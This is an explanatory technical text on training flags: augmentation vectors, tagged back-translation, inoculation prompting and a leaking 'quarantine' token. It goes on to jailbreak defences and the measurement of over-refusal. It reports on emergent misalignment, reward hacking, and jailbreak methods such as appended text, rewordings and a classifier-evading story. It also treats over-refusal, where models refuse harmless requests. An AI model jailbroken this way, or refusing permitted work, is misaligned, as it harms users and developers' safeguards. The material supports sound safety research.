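A network can also fail to use its flag. Jun and colleagues added a flag to Flow++, a different kind of generator, and its score improved from 3.08 to 2.98. But many of the learned flag vectors were similar, and images generated under different rotation settings looked alike. They concluded that the network had not learned to use the flag and would have improved about as much without it. A better score therefore doesn't prove that a network uses its flag. Changing the flag and comparing the outputs tests this more directly.

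### Setting the augmentation vector to zero

Diffusion models can use a more detailed flag. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) applied six geometric transformations to the training images, including flips, rotation, scaling and shifts. Along with each noisy image, they gave the network a vector of nine numbers describing how the image had been transformed.

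They designed the vector so that all zeros means "no augmentation". Rotation by an angle a, for example, enters as cos(a) − 1 and sin(a), which are both zero when a is zero. Setting the vector to zero when sampling gives ordinary images. Karras and colleagues trained two network architectures, and the table gives the FID of each:

| Dataset | Without the augmentations | With flagged augmentations |
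|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, class specified | 1.88 / 1.86 | 1.79 / 1.79 |
| CIFAR-10, no class specified | 2.05 / 1.99 | 1.97 / 1.98 |
| FFHQ (human faces) | 2.60 / 2.81 | 2.39 / 2.53 |
| AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 2.29 / 2.28 | 1.96 / 2.16 |

FID typically varied by about 2% between repeated measurements. Seven of the eight gains are larger than that, and the largest is 14%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vector, because Karras and colleagues added the vector and the new augmentations together.

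In a test for leaks, the generated images showed no trace of the transformations, even when every training image had received all of them. This test was demanding because the network would almost never have been trained on a vector of exactly zero, so it had to generalize to zero from how images changed with the vector's other values.

Ordinary flipping can teach a generator to produce mirrored text and logos. The vector also lets the generator learn from mirrored images without producing them.

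Colour corruption and image filtering were consistently harmful, even with the flag. Colour swaps had helped Jun and colleagues' small network, lowering its score from 2.82 to 2.75 (lower is better), so the right augmentations depend on the model. On ImageNet, Karras and colleagues saw no overfitting and used no augmentation.

### Tagged back-translation

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, which are scarcer than text in a single language. Back-translation creates more pairs. To train an English-to-French system, a developer takes French text, has an existing model translate it into English, and adds each pair to the training data. The French is genuine, but the English contains machine errors and machine style, unlike the human-written English that users will later enter.

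Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019), in *Tagged Back-Translation*, put a tag token at the start of each machine-generated source sentence in the training data. Users omit the tag when translating, which sets the flag to "clean". Other researchers had found that adding noise to the synthetic sentences improved translation. Caswell and colleagues showed that the noise helped mainly by marking which sentences were synthetic. The tag did this more simply, matching the noise method on English–German and beating it on English–Romanian.

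Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, studied what the tag prevents by separating test sentences into original text and translationese. Translationese is text that has already been translated from another language, and it tends to be simpler and more standardized. The scores below are for English to French on the 2014 test set, measured in BLEU, which rates overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

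| Training data | Original English | Translated English |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| With untagged back-translations | 26.1 | 39.6 |
| With tagged back-translations | 39.7 | 36.5 |

Untagged back-translation made the system better at translating English that was itself a translation, but much worse at translating original English, which is what most users have. Tagging the back-translated data reversed the loss on original English and kept about half of the gain on translated text. This drop on original English was the largest Marie and colleagues found, but untagged back-translation lowered the score for original text on every test set in all four language directions.

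The tag helped much less when real pairs were scarce. Marie and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200,000 real pairs and a million back-translations. The main experiment had 5.2 million real pairs for German or 32.8 million for French, and 25 million back-translations. The table gives the tag's average benefit on original text, in BLEU, calculated from the scores for each test set:

| Direction | Many real pairs | 200,000 real pairs |
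|---|---|---|
| German to English | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| English to German | +4.6 | +1.3 |
| French to English | +4.2 | +1.7 |
| English to French | +7.3 | 0.0 |

Marie and colleagues call the effect in the smaller experiment negligible. That is fair for English to French, but a gain of more than one point in the other directions probably justifies adding a single token.

Larger systems have used tags too. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), on a translation model for 200 languages, compares using a separate tag for each of three sources of secondary data, one tag for all three, and no tags. Its results support Caswell's view that tags help a model distinguish synthetic from natural data. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) used separate tags for back-translations, noisy text and real text. Giving back-translations their own tag improved BLEU, and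 the team always used the "real" tag at test time.

### When the tag makes translation worse

Leaving out the tag at test time is not always best. Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, trained an English-to-French system with tagged back-translations and tested it with and without the tag.

| Test sentences | No tag at test time | Tag at test time |
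|---|---|---|
| Originally written in English | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Originally written in French | 47.5 | 49.8 |

The tag lowered scores on one half of the test set and raised them by almost as much on the other, where the English text had been translated from French and so resembled the tagged training data. Marie and colleagues also found that adding the tag to original text lowered BLEU by 2.0 to 11.1 points, while adding it to translated text raised BLEU on six of eight test sets. Which setting counts as "clean" therefore depends on the user's text, and someone translating documents that are themselves translations may do better with the tag.

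BLEU can also rank the two settings wrongly. In another experiment, Riley and colleagues tagged real sentence pairs whose French side a classifier judged to be original French. On sentences first written in English, using the tag lowered BLEU from 44.6 to 41.5. But human raters more often preferred the tagged output for fluency, by 30.7% to 24.2%, with the rest undecided. The reference translations were translationese, so output that resembled translationese scored higher on BLEU. The raters often disagreed, however, so their preference is weak evidence.

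A tag that marks the wrong difference makes a translation system worse. Riley and colleagues also tagged sentence pairs by the relative lengths of the two sentences. On sentences first written in French, the tagged system scored 43.6 with one setting of the tag and 36.2 with the other, while an untagged system scored 44.5. Both settings also did worse than the untagged system on sentences first written in English.

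Tagging synthetic data does not always help, even when the tags are correct. In *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019), a tagged system trained on Vietnamese and English scored 1.78 BLEU below the best result of a competing method without tags, and 0.23 below ordinary back-translation with averaged checkpoints. On English–German, however, the same paper found that tagging beat ordinary back-translation by 1.88 BLEU.

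The clearest counterexample is a system for Bemba, a language spoken in Zambia. *Bemba Speech Translation* (Al Farouq, Wassie and Moslem, 2025) adapted a small No Language Left Behind model with 82,000 real pairs from BIG-C, a collection of conversations about images. It then added 20,000 back-translations, after removing those the translation model had produced with low confidence. The table gives BLEU on BIG-C and on FLORES-200, a general translation test.

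| Training data | FLORES-200 | BIG-C |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-C only | 18.13 | 27.83 |
| With filtered back-translations, tagged | 19.82 | 28.04 |
| With filtered back-translations, untagged | 21.67 | 27.82 |

On FLORES-200, the back-translations added 3.54 points without the tag but only 1.69 with it, so tagging removed about half of the benefit. Al Farouq and colleagues suggest that the filtered data were good enough not to need separating, but they can't confirm this because they did not train a system on unfiltered, untagged data.

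Another possible explanation is that the real data was too narrow. All the untagged sentences came from conversations about images, so the absence of a tag also indicated that kind of conversation. FLORES-200 contains other kinds of text, for which the back-translations may have been better training data. The tag did no harm on BIG-C, which fits this explanation, though the difference there is only 0.22 points.

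### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which two research groups introduced in 2025, uses a prompt as a flag. When training examples would teach a language model a useful skill but also an unwanted behaviour, the developer adds a prompt that requests the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious evil assistant", and removes it after training. If the method works, the model has the skill with or without the prompt but shows the unwanted behaviour only when the prompt is present.

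A common test case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Researchers don't perturb the inputs in these experiments, and they measure how often a behaviour appears rather than clean or robust accuracy. The results therefore can't show how well a flag would preserve clean accuracy, but they do show what can go wrong when a model is supposed to separate what it learns with a flag from what it learns without one.

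One failure is that wanted behaviour also becomes tied to the prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, February 2026) calls this conditionalization, meaning that after training, a behaviour appears much more strongly with a particular cue than with varied prompts that lack it. The cue can be unrelated to the behaviour. In some experiments, training with a prompt that stated an irrelevant fact suppressed the trained traits when the prompt was later removed.

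They repeated and extended seven published experiments. In one, a model learned to answer in French, which was wanted, and playfully, which was not. Their ratings of the evidence for three effects are:

| Training data | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation prompt reduces wanted and unwanted traits | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of traits, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
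| Spanish and capital letters | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking (gaming the stated criteria) | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Programming exercises | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

In the experiments on medical advice and insecure code, the "wanted" trait was the narrow harmful task itself, even though a developer would not want it. The unwanted trait was the spread of harmful behavior to other topics.

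Rephrasing means replacing the fixed prompt with many versions of the same request, often thousands, so that the model can't tie what it learns to one wording. This usually brought back both the wanted and the unwanted trait, but for two pairs of traits, including French and capital letters, it restored the wanted trait and kept the unwanted one suppressed. Rephrasing eliminated the protection against emergent misalignment with insecure code and removed most of it with reward hacking.

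Even swapping one neutral prompt for another can distort the results. In the insecure-code experiment, emergent misalignment was lower when the neutral system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. A researcher who compared this model with one trained and tested on the same prompt could wrongly attribute the difference to an inoculation prompt. Riché and Warncke recommend including irrelevant prompts as a baseline and testing every model with a prompt that none of them saw in training.

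They think inoculation prompting, when it works well, mainly suppresses the trait named in the prompt, and they do not conclude that it works only through conditionalization. Their evidence on the size of each effect is limited because each plotted result comes from one random seed and the models are relatively weak.

### A leaking quarantine token

An ordinary prompt consists of words that the model already associates with many other things. In September 2026, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by inventing a new token and teaching the model its meaning before the harmful training began. They worked with a language model of 120 billion parameters:

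1. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. These describe AI systems that may misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, but behave normally elsewhere. The mix also included 300 million tokens of ordinary text.
2. They taught the model to hold a conversation, with 200,000 examples that never mention the token.
3. They trained it to give risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. In some versions, the answers were also in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse.
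4. They removed the token and tested the model.

The model gave risky advice in 21% of answers and averaged 17% across six broader tests of misalignment. A model given the same prompts but not the synthetic documents had rates of 49% and 41%. The harmless writing styles still carried over. Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 versions of the prompt, prevented more of the risky advice and did about equally well on the broader tests.

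O'Brien and colleagues then put related words in the system prompt without using the token:

| System prompt at test time | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Assistant in "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Assistant in "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Assistant in "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The ordinary word "quarantine" undid almost all of the protection. Before the training on risky advice, all four prompts had given 0% and 2%, so the words alone did not cause the misbehaviour. A developer can stop the model from producing a special token but can't keep every related word out of its conversations. O'Brien and colleagues note that Dubiński and colleagues already found the same kind of leak with ordinary inoculation prompts.

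Other features of the training data can become flags by accident. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded a model both for risky advice and for following detailed formatting instructions. Afterwards, adding such instructions to a question made misaligned answers more likely, even without the token. Models trained with ordinary inoculation prompts were hardly affected.

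The token's meaning explains only part of its effect. When the synthetic documents linked quarantine mode to harmless behaviour, such as relating every question to baking, risky advice still fell by about 9 points on average and broader misalignment by about 13. Conditionalization is one possible reason.

The method is also hard to tune. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of synthetic documents and rose again with 1.8 billion. The same method was ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion. The carried-over styles are a weak test of useful learning, since the model's earlier training data probably included all of them. Testing a new skill would be more informative.

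### What makes a flag work

A simple calculation shows when it pays to separate two kinds of data. Suppose a model must learn one number from n clean measurements and m augmented ones. Every measurement has random error with variance σ², and the augmented ones are also off by a fixed amount b. Without a flag, the model averages everything:

expected squared error = σ²/(n + m) + (m/(n + m))² × b²

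With a flag that separates the two groups completely, it uses only the clean measurements, and the error is σ²/n. The flag gives the smaller error exactly when:

b² > σ² × (1/n + 1/m)

For example, let σ = 10 and b = 1. With 100 clean and 500 augmented measurements, the flag raises the error from 0.86 to 1.00. With 1,000 clean and 5,000 augmented measurements, it lowers the error from 0.71 to 0.10.

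This agrees with the translation results. Marie's tag helped most when real pairs were plentiful, and filtering the Bemba data may have reduced b enough to make the tag unnecessary. Neural networks can do better than the calculation suggests, because they don't have to separate the data completely. Ideally, a network uses the flag only for the difference b and learns everything else from both groups. That requires four conditions:

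1. The user knows the right setting at test time. For an image generator, it is always "no augmentation". For a translation system, it can depend on where the text came from, and for a classifier under attack, the image may not reveal it.
2. The data types really differ, and the flag marks that difference. A developer can check by training once without the flag. If the clean results are just as good, the flag is unnecessary.
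3. Useful learning crosses the flag. The test is to compare the model in clean mode with one trained only on clean data. In the Bemba system, about half of the benefit crossed.
4. Unwanted learning does not cross. Testing only the exact "clean" setting isn't enough, as the quarantine token showed. The developer should also try prompts that resemble the flag and formats that appeared often in the flagged data.

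The last two conditions are hard to meet together, since rephrasing a prompt often lets both wanted and unwanted behaviour through. How well a model can meet both probably depends on what it can learn about the flag from its training data. Jun and colleagues' generator is trained on images under many settings, including "no change", so it can learn exactly what each setting alters. A translation system is trained on real sentences without the tag. In inoculation prompting, by contrast, every example of the new task carries a prompt. If all the answers are both French and playful, the model can tell only from the prompt's meaning that the prompt accounts for the playfulness but not the French.

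This suggests that developers who have some examples showing only the wanted behaviour could remedy the problem by including them in training without the prompt. Even a few would give the model direct evidence of which behaviour should remain when the flag is off.

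## Keeping language models useful on ordinary requests

Adversarial training prepares a language model for users who try to trick it, whereas inoculation prompts limit what it learns from bad training examples. Here the perturbed input is an adversarial prompt, often called a jailbreak, which disguises a harmful request so that the model helps with something its developer trained it to refuse. Some attacks search for extra text to append, some use a second language model to reword the request, and some try many random variations. There is usually no perturbation budget, since attackers can change every word as long as they still ask for the same thing.

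To check a language model's clean accuracy, developers need to measure both its performance on ordinary tasks, such as exam questions or conversation, and its over-refusal, or how often it refuses harmless requests. A model can keep its exam scores after adversarial training and still refuse many of those requests.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In an early experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). A separate classifier with 304 million parameters scored each continuation, and the system discarded any in which a character seemed to be injured.

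The team trained the classifier on 166,210 ordinary snippets and then attacked it in three rounds, looking for injuries that it would let through:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, using a web page that showed the classifier's score.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier still accepted.
3. Contractors wrote 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

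After each round, the team added the new snippets to the training data, removed an equal number of ordinary ones to keep its size the same, and trained a new classifier.

| Classifier | Time to find a failure, with the tool | Without the tool | Injuries missed in ordinary stories | Harmless continuations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 13 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
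| After all three rounds | 26 minutes | 44 minutes | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, and performance on ordinary stories did not change. However, with two misses on the ordinary stories, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected a modest change.

Rejecting a quarter of harmless continuations also did little damage in this setting, because the generator could write another one. Judges chose the filtered story over the unfiltered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be much less useful, since the user would get no other answer.

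A few months later, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly sampled stories. In about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a colleague produced an explicit, gory death that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of being an injury.

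The post attributes the problem partly to the training examples. Contractors had mostly written borderline cases, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attacks. If so, the time needed to find a failure overstates the classifier's robustness, much as a short PGD run can overstate an image classifier's.

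### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Searching through possible wordings for a new attack at every training step is slow. R2D2, an early method for chat models, needed about 2,570 passes through the model to produce one adversarial prompt. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by perturbing the numbers that represent the words.

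A language model first converts each token, which is a word or part of one, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Nobody can change a word by 5%, but an embedding can change by any amount, so an attack much like PGD works on it. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) repeats these steps:

1. Take a harmful request, together with a refusal and an example of a harmful reply.
2. Add a change δ to the embeddings of the request. For each token, its size is at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's, depending on the model.
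3. Adjust δ over ten gradient steps to make the harmful reply more likely.
4. Hold δ fixed and update the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
5. In the same update, train on ordinary conversations without any perturbation.

The loss has one term for each of these goals:

loss = −ln p(refusal | x + δ) + ln p(harmful reply | x + δ) − ln p(good reply | harmless prompt)

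The last term serves the same purpose as the clean loss in hybrid training, but it matters more in CAT. An image network trained only on perturbed images still has to tell the classes apart, but CAT's perturbed prompts are all harmful and should all be refused, so a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first two terms.

One batch takes 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2. Robustness to perturbed embeddings largely carried over to real prompts, even though a perturbed embedding usually matches no actual word. On one model with seven billion parameters, an attack that repeatedly reworded the request succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2, though this test used only 40 harmful requests.

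Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the perturbation deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) split the model into a function f, which turns the text x into activations (the numbers that layers pass to one another), and a function g, which turns the activations into probabilities for the next token. PGD finds a limited change δ to the activations that makes a harmful reply more likely, and training then makes g(f(x) + δ) produce the harmless one. Deeper activations represent meaning more abstractly than embeddings do, so one perturbation there may have the same effect as many wordings. LAT also needs a separate set of harmless examples.

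Xhonneux and colleagues proposed a variant of CAT, called CAPO, that needs no harmless data. It limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h compares how strongly the attacked model prefers the refusal to the harmful reply with how strongly the original model did without an attack. It is the logarithm of the ratio of these two preferences. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means a preference e² ≈ 7.4 times as strong. The loss rises again when h exceeds the target, so training does not keep making refusals more likely. On the Gemma model, larger perturbations and smaller values of β increased robustness but lowered exam scores, the same kind of trade-off that ε and β control in image models.

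Two papers refine CAT. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to the adversarial examples that the model handles worst, and reports fewer successful attacks with a similar drop in usefulness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) aims to keep replies useful by relaxing the thresholds at which CAT stops reducing the adversarial loss. It measures usefulness by having a judge model compare the replies with those of an older model.

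### Refusals that exam scores miss

Most papers check usefulness with tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Xhonneux and colleagues showed that these tests can mislead, partly because evaluators usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message in every real conversation. Some tests only compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so they can't show whether the model would refuse to answer.

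The R2D2 model looked useful on such tests, but in chat it refused "Tell me a story" and answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training were mostly blunt commands, so it had learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. This made it less safe as well as less useful, because it answered harmful requests when they were phrased politely.

A comparison from July 2026 shows how much exam scores can miss. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, trained Qwen3-8B with two methods and stopped each when the model's scores on general benchmarks began to fall. The first method was LAT, with 4,947 harmful and 165,297 harmless prompts. The second was their own variant, latent personality alignment (LPA), which trains the model to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires,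 such as "I insult people", while PGD pushes its activations towards agreement.

They then tested both models on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The original model refused 53% of them, the LPA model 66% and the LAT model 99%. The stopping rule was supposed to preserve usefulness, but its tests did not detect these refusals. The 165,297 harmless prompts did not prevent them either, perhaps because too few sounded dangerous.

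LPA's lower over-refusal is promising, but the evidence for its robustness is incomplete. Merzouk and colleagues did not design an attack against it. On Mistral-7B, a model with less safety training, 33% of plain harmful requests still succeeded after LPA, down from 79%.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, October 2026) reports the same pattern. In its method, ASD, the model answers an adversarial prompt while a frozen copy is given the original request, which it would refuse. At each token of the answer, training moves the attacked model's probabilities towards those of the copy. This resembles the TRADES penalty with the predictions on the clean input held fixed, as in ARAT. ASD also teaches the model to switch to refusing after it has begun to comply.

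The table compares ASD with three other defences. DAT trains on a wider variety of harmful prompts, and circuit breakers disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful replies. An attack on a request counts as successful if any of five methods works. XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones.

| Model and defence | Attack success | MMLU | XSTest prompts answered |
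|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 100% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 100% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 96% | 61.9% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 98% | 63.6% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8% | 63.3% | 44.0% |

ASD lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 0.7 points and the share of XSTest prompts that the model answered by 52.8 points. Circuit breakers kept nearly all of Llama's helpfulness, but at least one attack still worked on almost every request. On Llama, ASD was more robust and slightly more helpful than DAT, so a more robust method is not always less helpful.

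After training, the Qwen model refused 68% of harmless prompts containing words with a second, violent meaning, such as "kill", up from 8% before. Refusals of prompts with figurative language rose from 4% to 64%. Each type had only 25 prompts, but changes this large are not due to chance. In one case, the model called it inappropriate to terminate a Python process and then gave the commands for doing so.

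### What reduces over-refusal

In February 2026, Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared several defences on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Their own method looks for a refusal direction, a pattern in the activations without which the model stops refusing. It removes that pattern and trains the model to refuse without it, then repeats the process up to ten times, so that a jailbreak would have to suppress several patterns at once. These are averages over the five models, calculated from their results:

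| Defence | Attack success | General accuracy | Ordinary prompts answered | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 63.4% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 62.7% | 94.7% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 62.1% | 94.0% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 62.9% | 97.5% | 79.6% |

CAT reduced compliance by 3.7 points on ordinary prompts from an instruction-following dataset and by 46.0 points on XSTest. Coalson and Hong average the two kinds of prompt into a single compliance rate, which understates the loss for people who ask about sensitive subjects.

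The fail-closed method had an advantage on XSTest because its training data included 200 of the 250 safe prompts. The test used the other 50, which are new to the model but come from the same categories. The method's lead over CAT and LAT may therefore shrink on a different set of prompts.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on the test. Coalson and Hong averaged over six attacks and found a 2.0% success rate against Llama-3-8B trained with LAT. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found 96%, but they counted a request as broken if any attack worked, as AutoAttack does for images. One of their attacks, which used 1,024 prepared prompts per request, succeeded on 92% of requests by itself. Results from the two groups therefore shouldn't be ranked together.

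Experiments within each study give better evidence about what preserves helpfulness. The most important factor is a loss on harmless prompts that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for one round with and without this loss. The model answered 75.6% of XSTest prompts with the loss and none without it. After ordinary training on refusals, it answered 40.4% with the loss and 1.2% without it.

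Coalson and Hong varied the weight λ of a similar loss, the KL divergence between the original and new models' outputs on harmless prompts. Raising λ from 0 to 2 on a small Gemma model increased the share of harmless prompts answered from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Most of the benefit came below λ = 1. A developer should tune this weight before trying a new defence, as one would tune β for TRADES.

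Coalson and Hong had the original model write the refusals and answers used for training. When they used fixed replies instead, mostly from another model, the share of harmless prompts answered was about 5 percentage points lower and attacks succeeded more often. Fixed replies also teach the model a new style unrelated to safety.

### Separate classifiers

A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and put classifiers around it, as Redwood did with its story generator. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model generates it and can stop generation at any token.

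The training data start from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals but permits explaining school chemistry. The team produced the data as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions on all the listed subjects, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs transform the text by translating it, paraphrasing it or wrapping it in known jailbreak styles.
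3. An automated attacker writes further jailbreaks.
4. The team adds a pool of harmless text from contractors.

The harmless half of the data has the same purpose as the harmless prompts in CAT. Transforming harmless text as well as harmful text should also stop the classifier from treating every translation or odd format as an attack.

An early version shows that robustness can come from refusing too much. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none found a jailbreak that answered all ten test questions in enough detail. But this version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

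Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of permitted subjects, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. The new system blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks had tested the early version, not this one. The new system covered only chemical weapons. When the improved method covered the early version's broader list of subjects, its false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

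Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the successor use much less compute by screening in two stages. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations the chat model has already computed, checks every exchange with almost no extra compute. If its score is high, a larger classifier reads the prompt and reply together, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reached the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

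A false alarm at the first stage only adds computation, whereas a false alarm from a single classifier leaves the user without an answer. Out of ten million requests, the probe would escalate about 550,000 and the system would refuse about 5,000, so over 99% of the escalated requests would be cleared.

The 0.05% and the earlier 0.38 points have different denominators, so comparing them directly doesn't show that refusals fell by 87%, from 38,000 to 5,000 per ten million. The 0.38 points are extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The 0.05% is a share of individual requests during a month-long trial on live traffic. If conversations averaged five requests, ten million requests would make up two million conversations, and the older system's extra refusals would affect about 7,600 of them.

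Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and measured all their systems per request, which allows a fairer comparison:

| System | Requests refused | Refusals per ten million | Added computation, older design = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 7,300 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 0.038% | 3,800 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
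| Two stages, no probe | 0.036% | 3,600 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with probe | 0.050% | 5,000 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

On this measure, the final system refuses about a third less than the older design. It refuses more than the two-stage version without a probe, so the probe's main benefit is reducing computation. If the rebuilt design needed about as much computation as the original, the final system would increase computation by less than 1%. One serious jailbreak is too few to show that the final system is more robust than the two systems above it in the table, and the systems did not all guard the same Claude model.

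Some of the 5,000 refusals are presumably correct, so 5,000 is an upper limit on over-refusal. But the mistaken refusals probably fall on a small group of users. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry and received all 5,000 refusals, 5% of chemistry requests would be refused. Sharma and colleagues did find that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

### Choosing harmless test prompts

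An evaluator needs several sets of prompts, because no single set can measure the experience of both the average user and the worst-affected user. The evaluator should also run the original model on every set, since that model may already refuse many of the prompts.

1. Sample real traffic at random to estimate the overall refusal rate. Rare refusals need large samples. At a rate of 0.05%, 5,000 requests would contain two or three refusals, and it takes about 200,000 to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the rate.
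2. Add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest and OR-Bench. They should include violent words with innocent meanings, fiction, history, and questions about safety or medicine. OR-Bench-Hard-1K consists of prompts that widely used models tend to refuse, so its rates say little about ordinary traffic and are best for comparing models.
3. Copy the style of the harmful training data. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands in the same blunt grammar as their harmful requests, which exposed the R2D2 model's mistake. Polite versions of the harmful requests test the opposite error.
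4. Include questions from the professions closest to the forbidden subjects. For a chemical-weapons filter, these are chemists' questions, and Sharma and colleagues took some from university-level exams.
5. Keep the test sets out of training, preferably by using a different source. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama on harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts from two other collections and kept XSTest for testing.
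6. Use the chat template and system prompt that real users will get, with any classifiers switched on.
7. Read the replies or have a capable model judge them. On XSTest, the ASD-trained Qwen model gave 1 flat refusal and 169 indirect ones, which a search for stock phrases such as "I can't" could miss.

Developers can also use the prompts to set a classifier's threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the prompt and reply classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. The limits were 0.5 percentage points of added refusals on real multi-turn conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench. Setting such limits before training prevents a developer from accepting whatever over-refusal the most robust model has. If the prompts are used to choose a threshold, however, the final estimate of over-refusal needs a new set.
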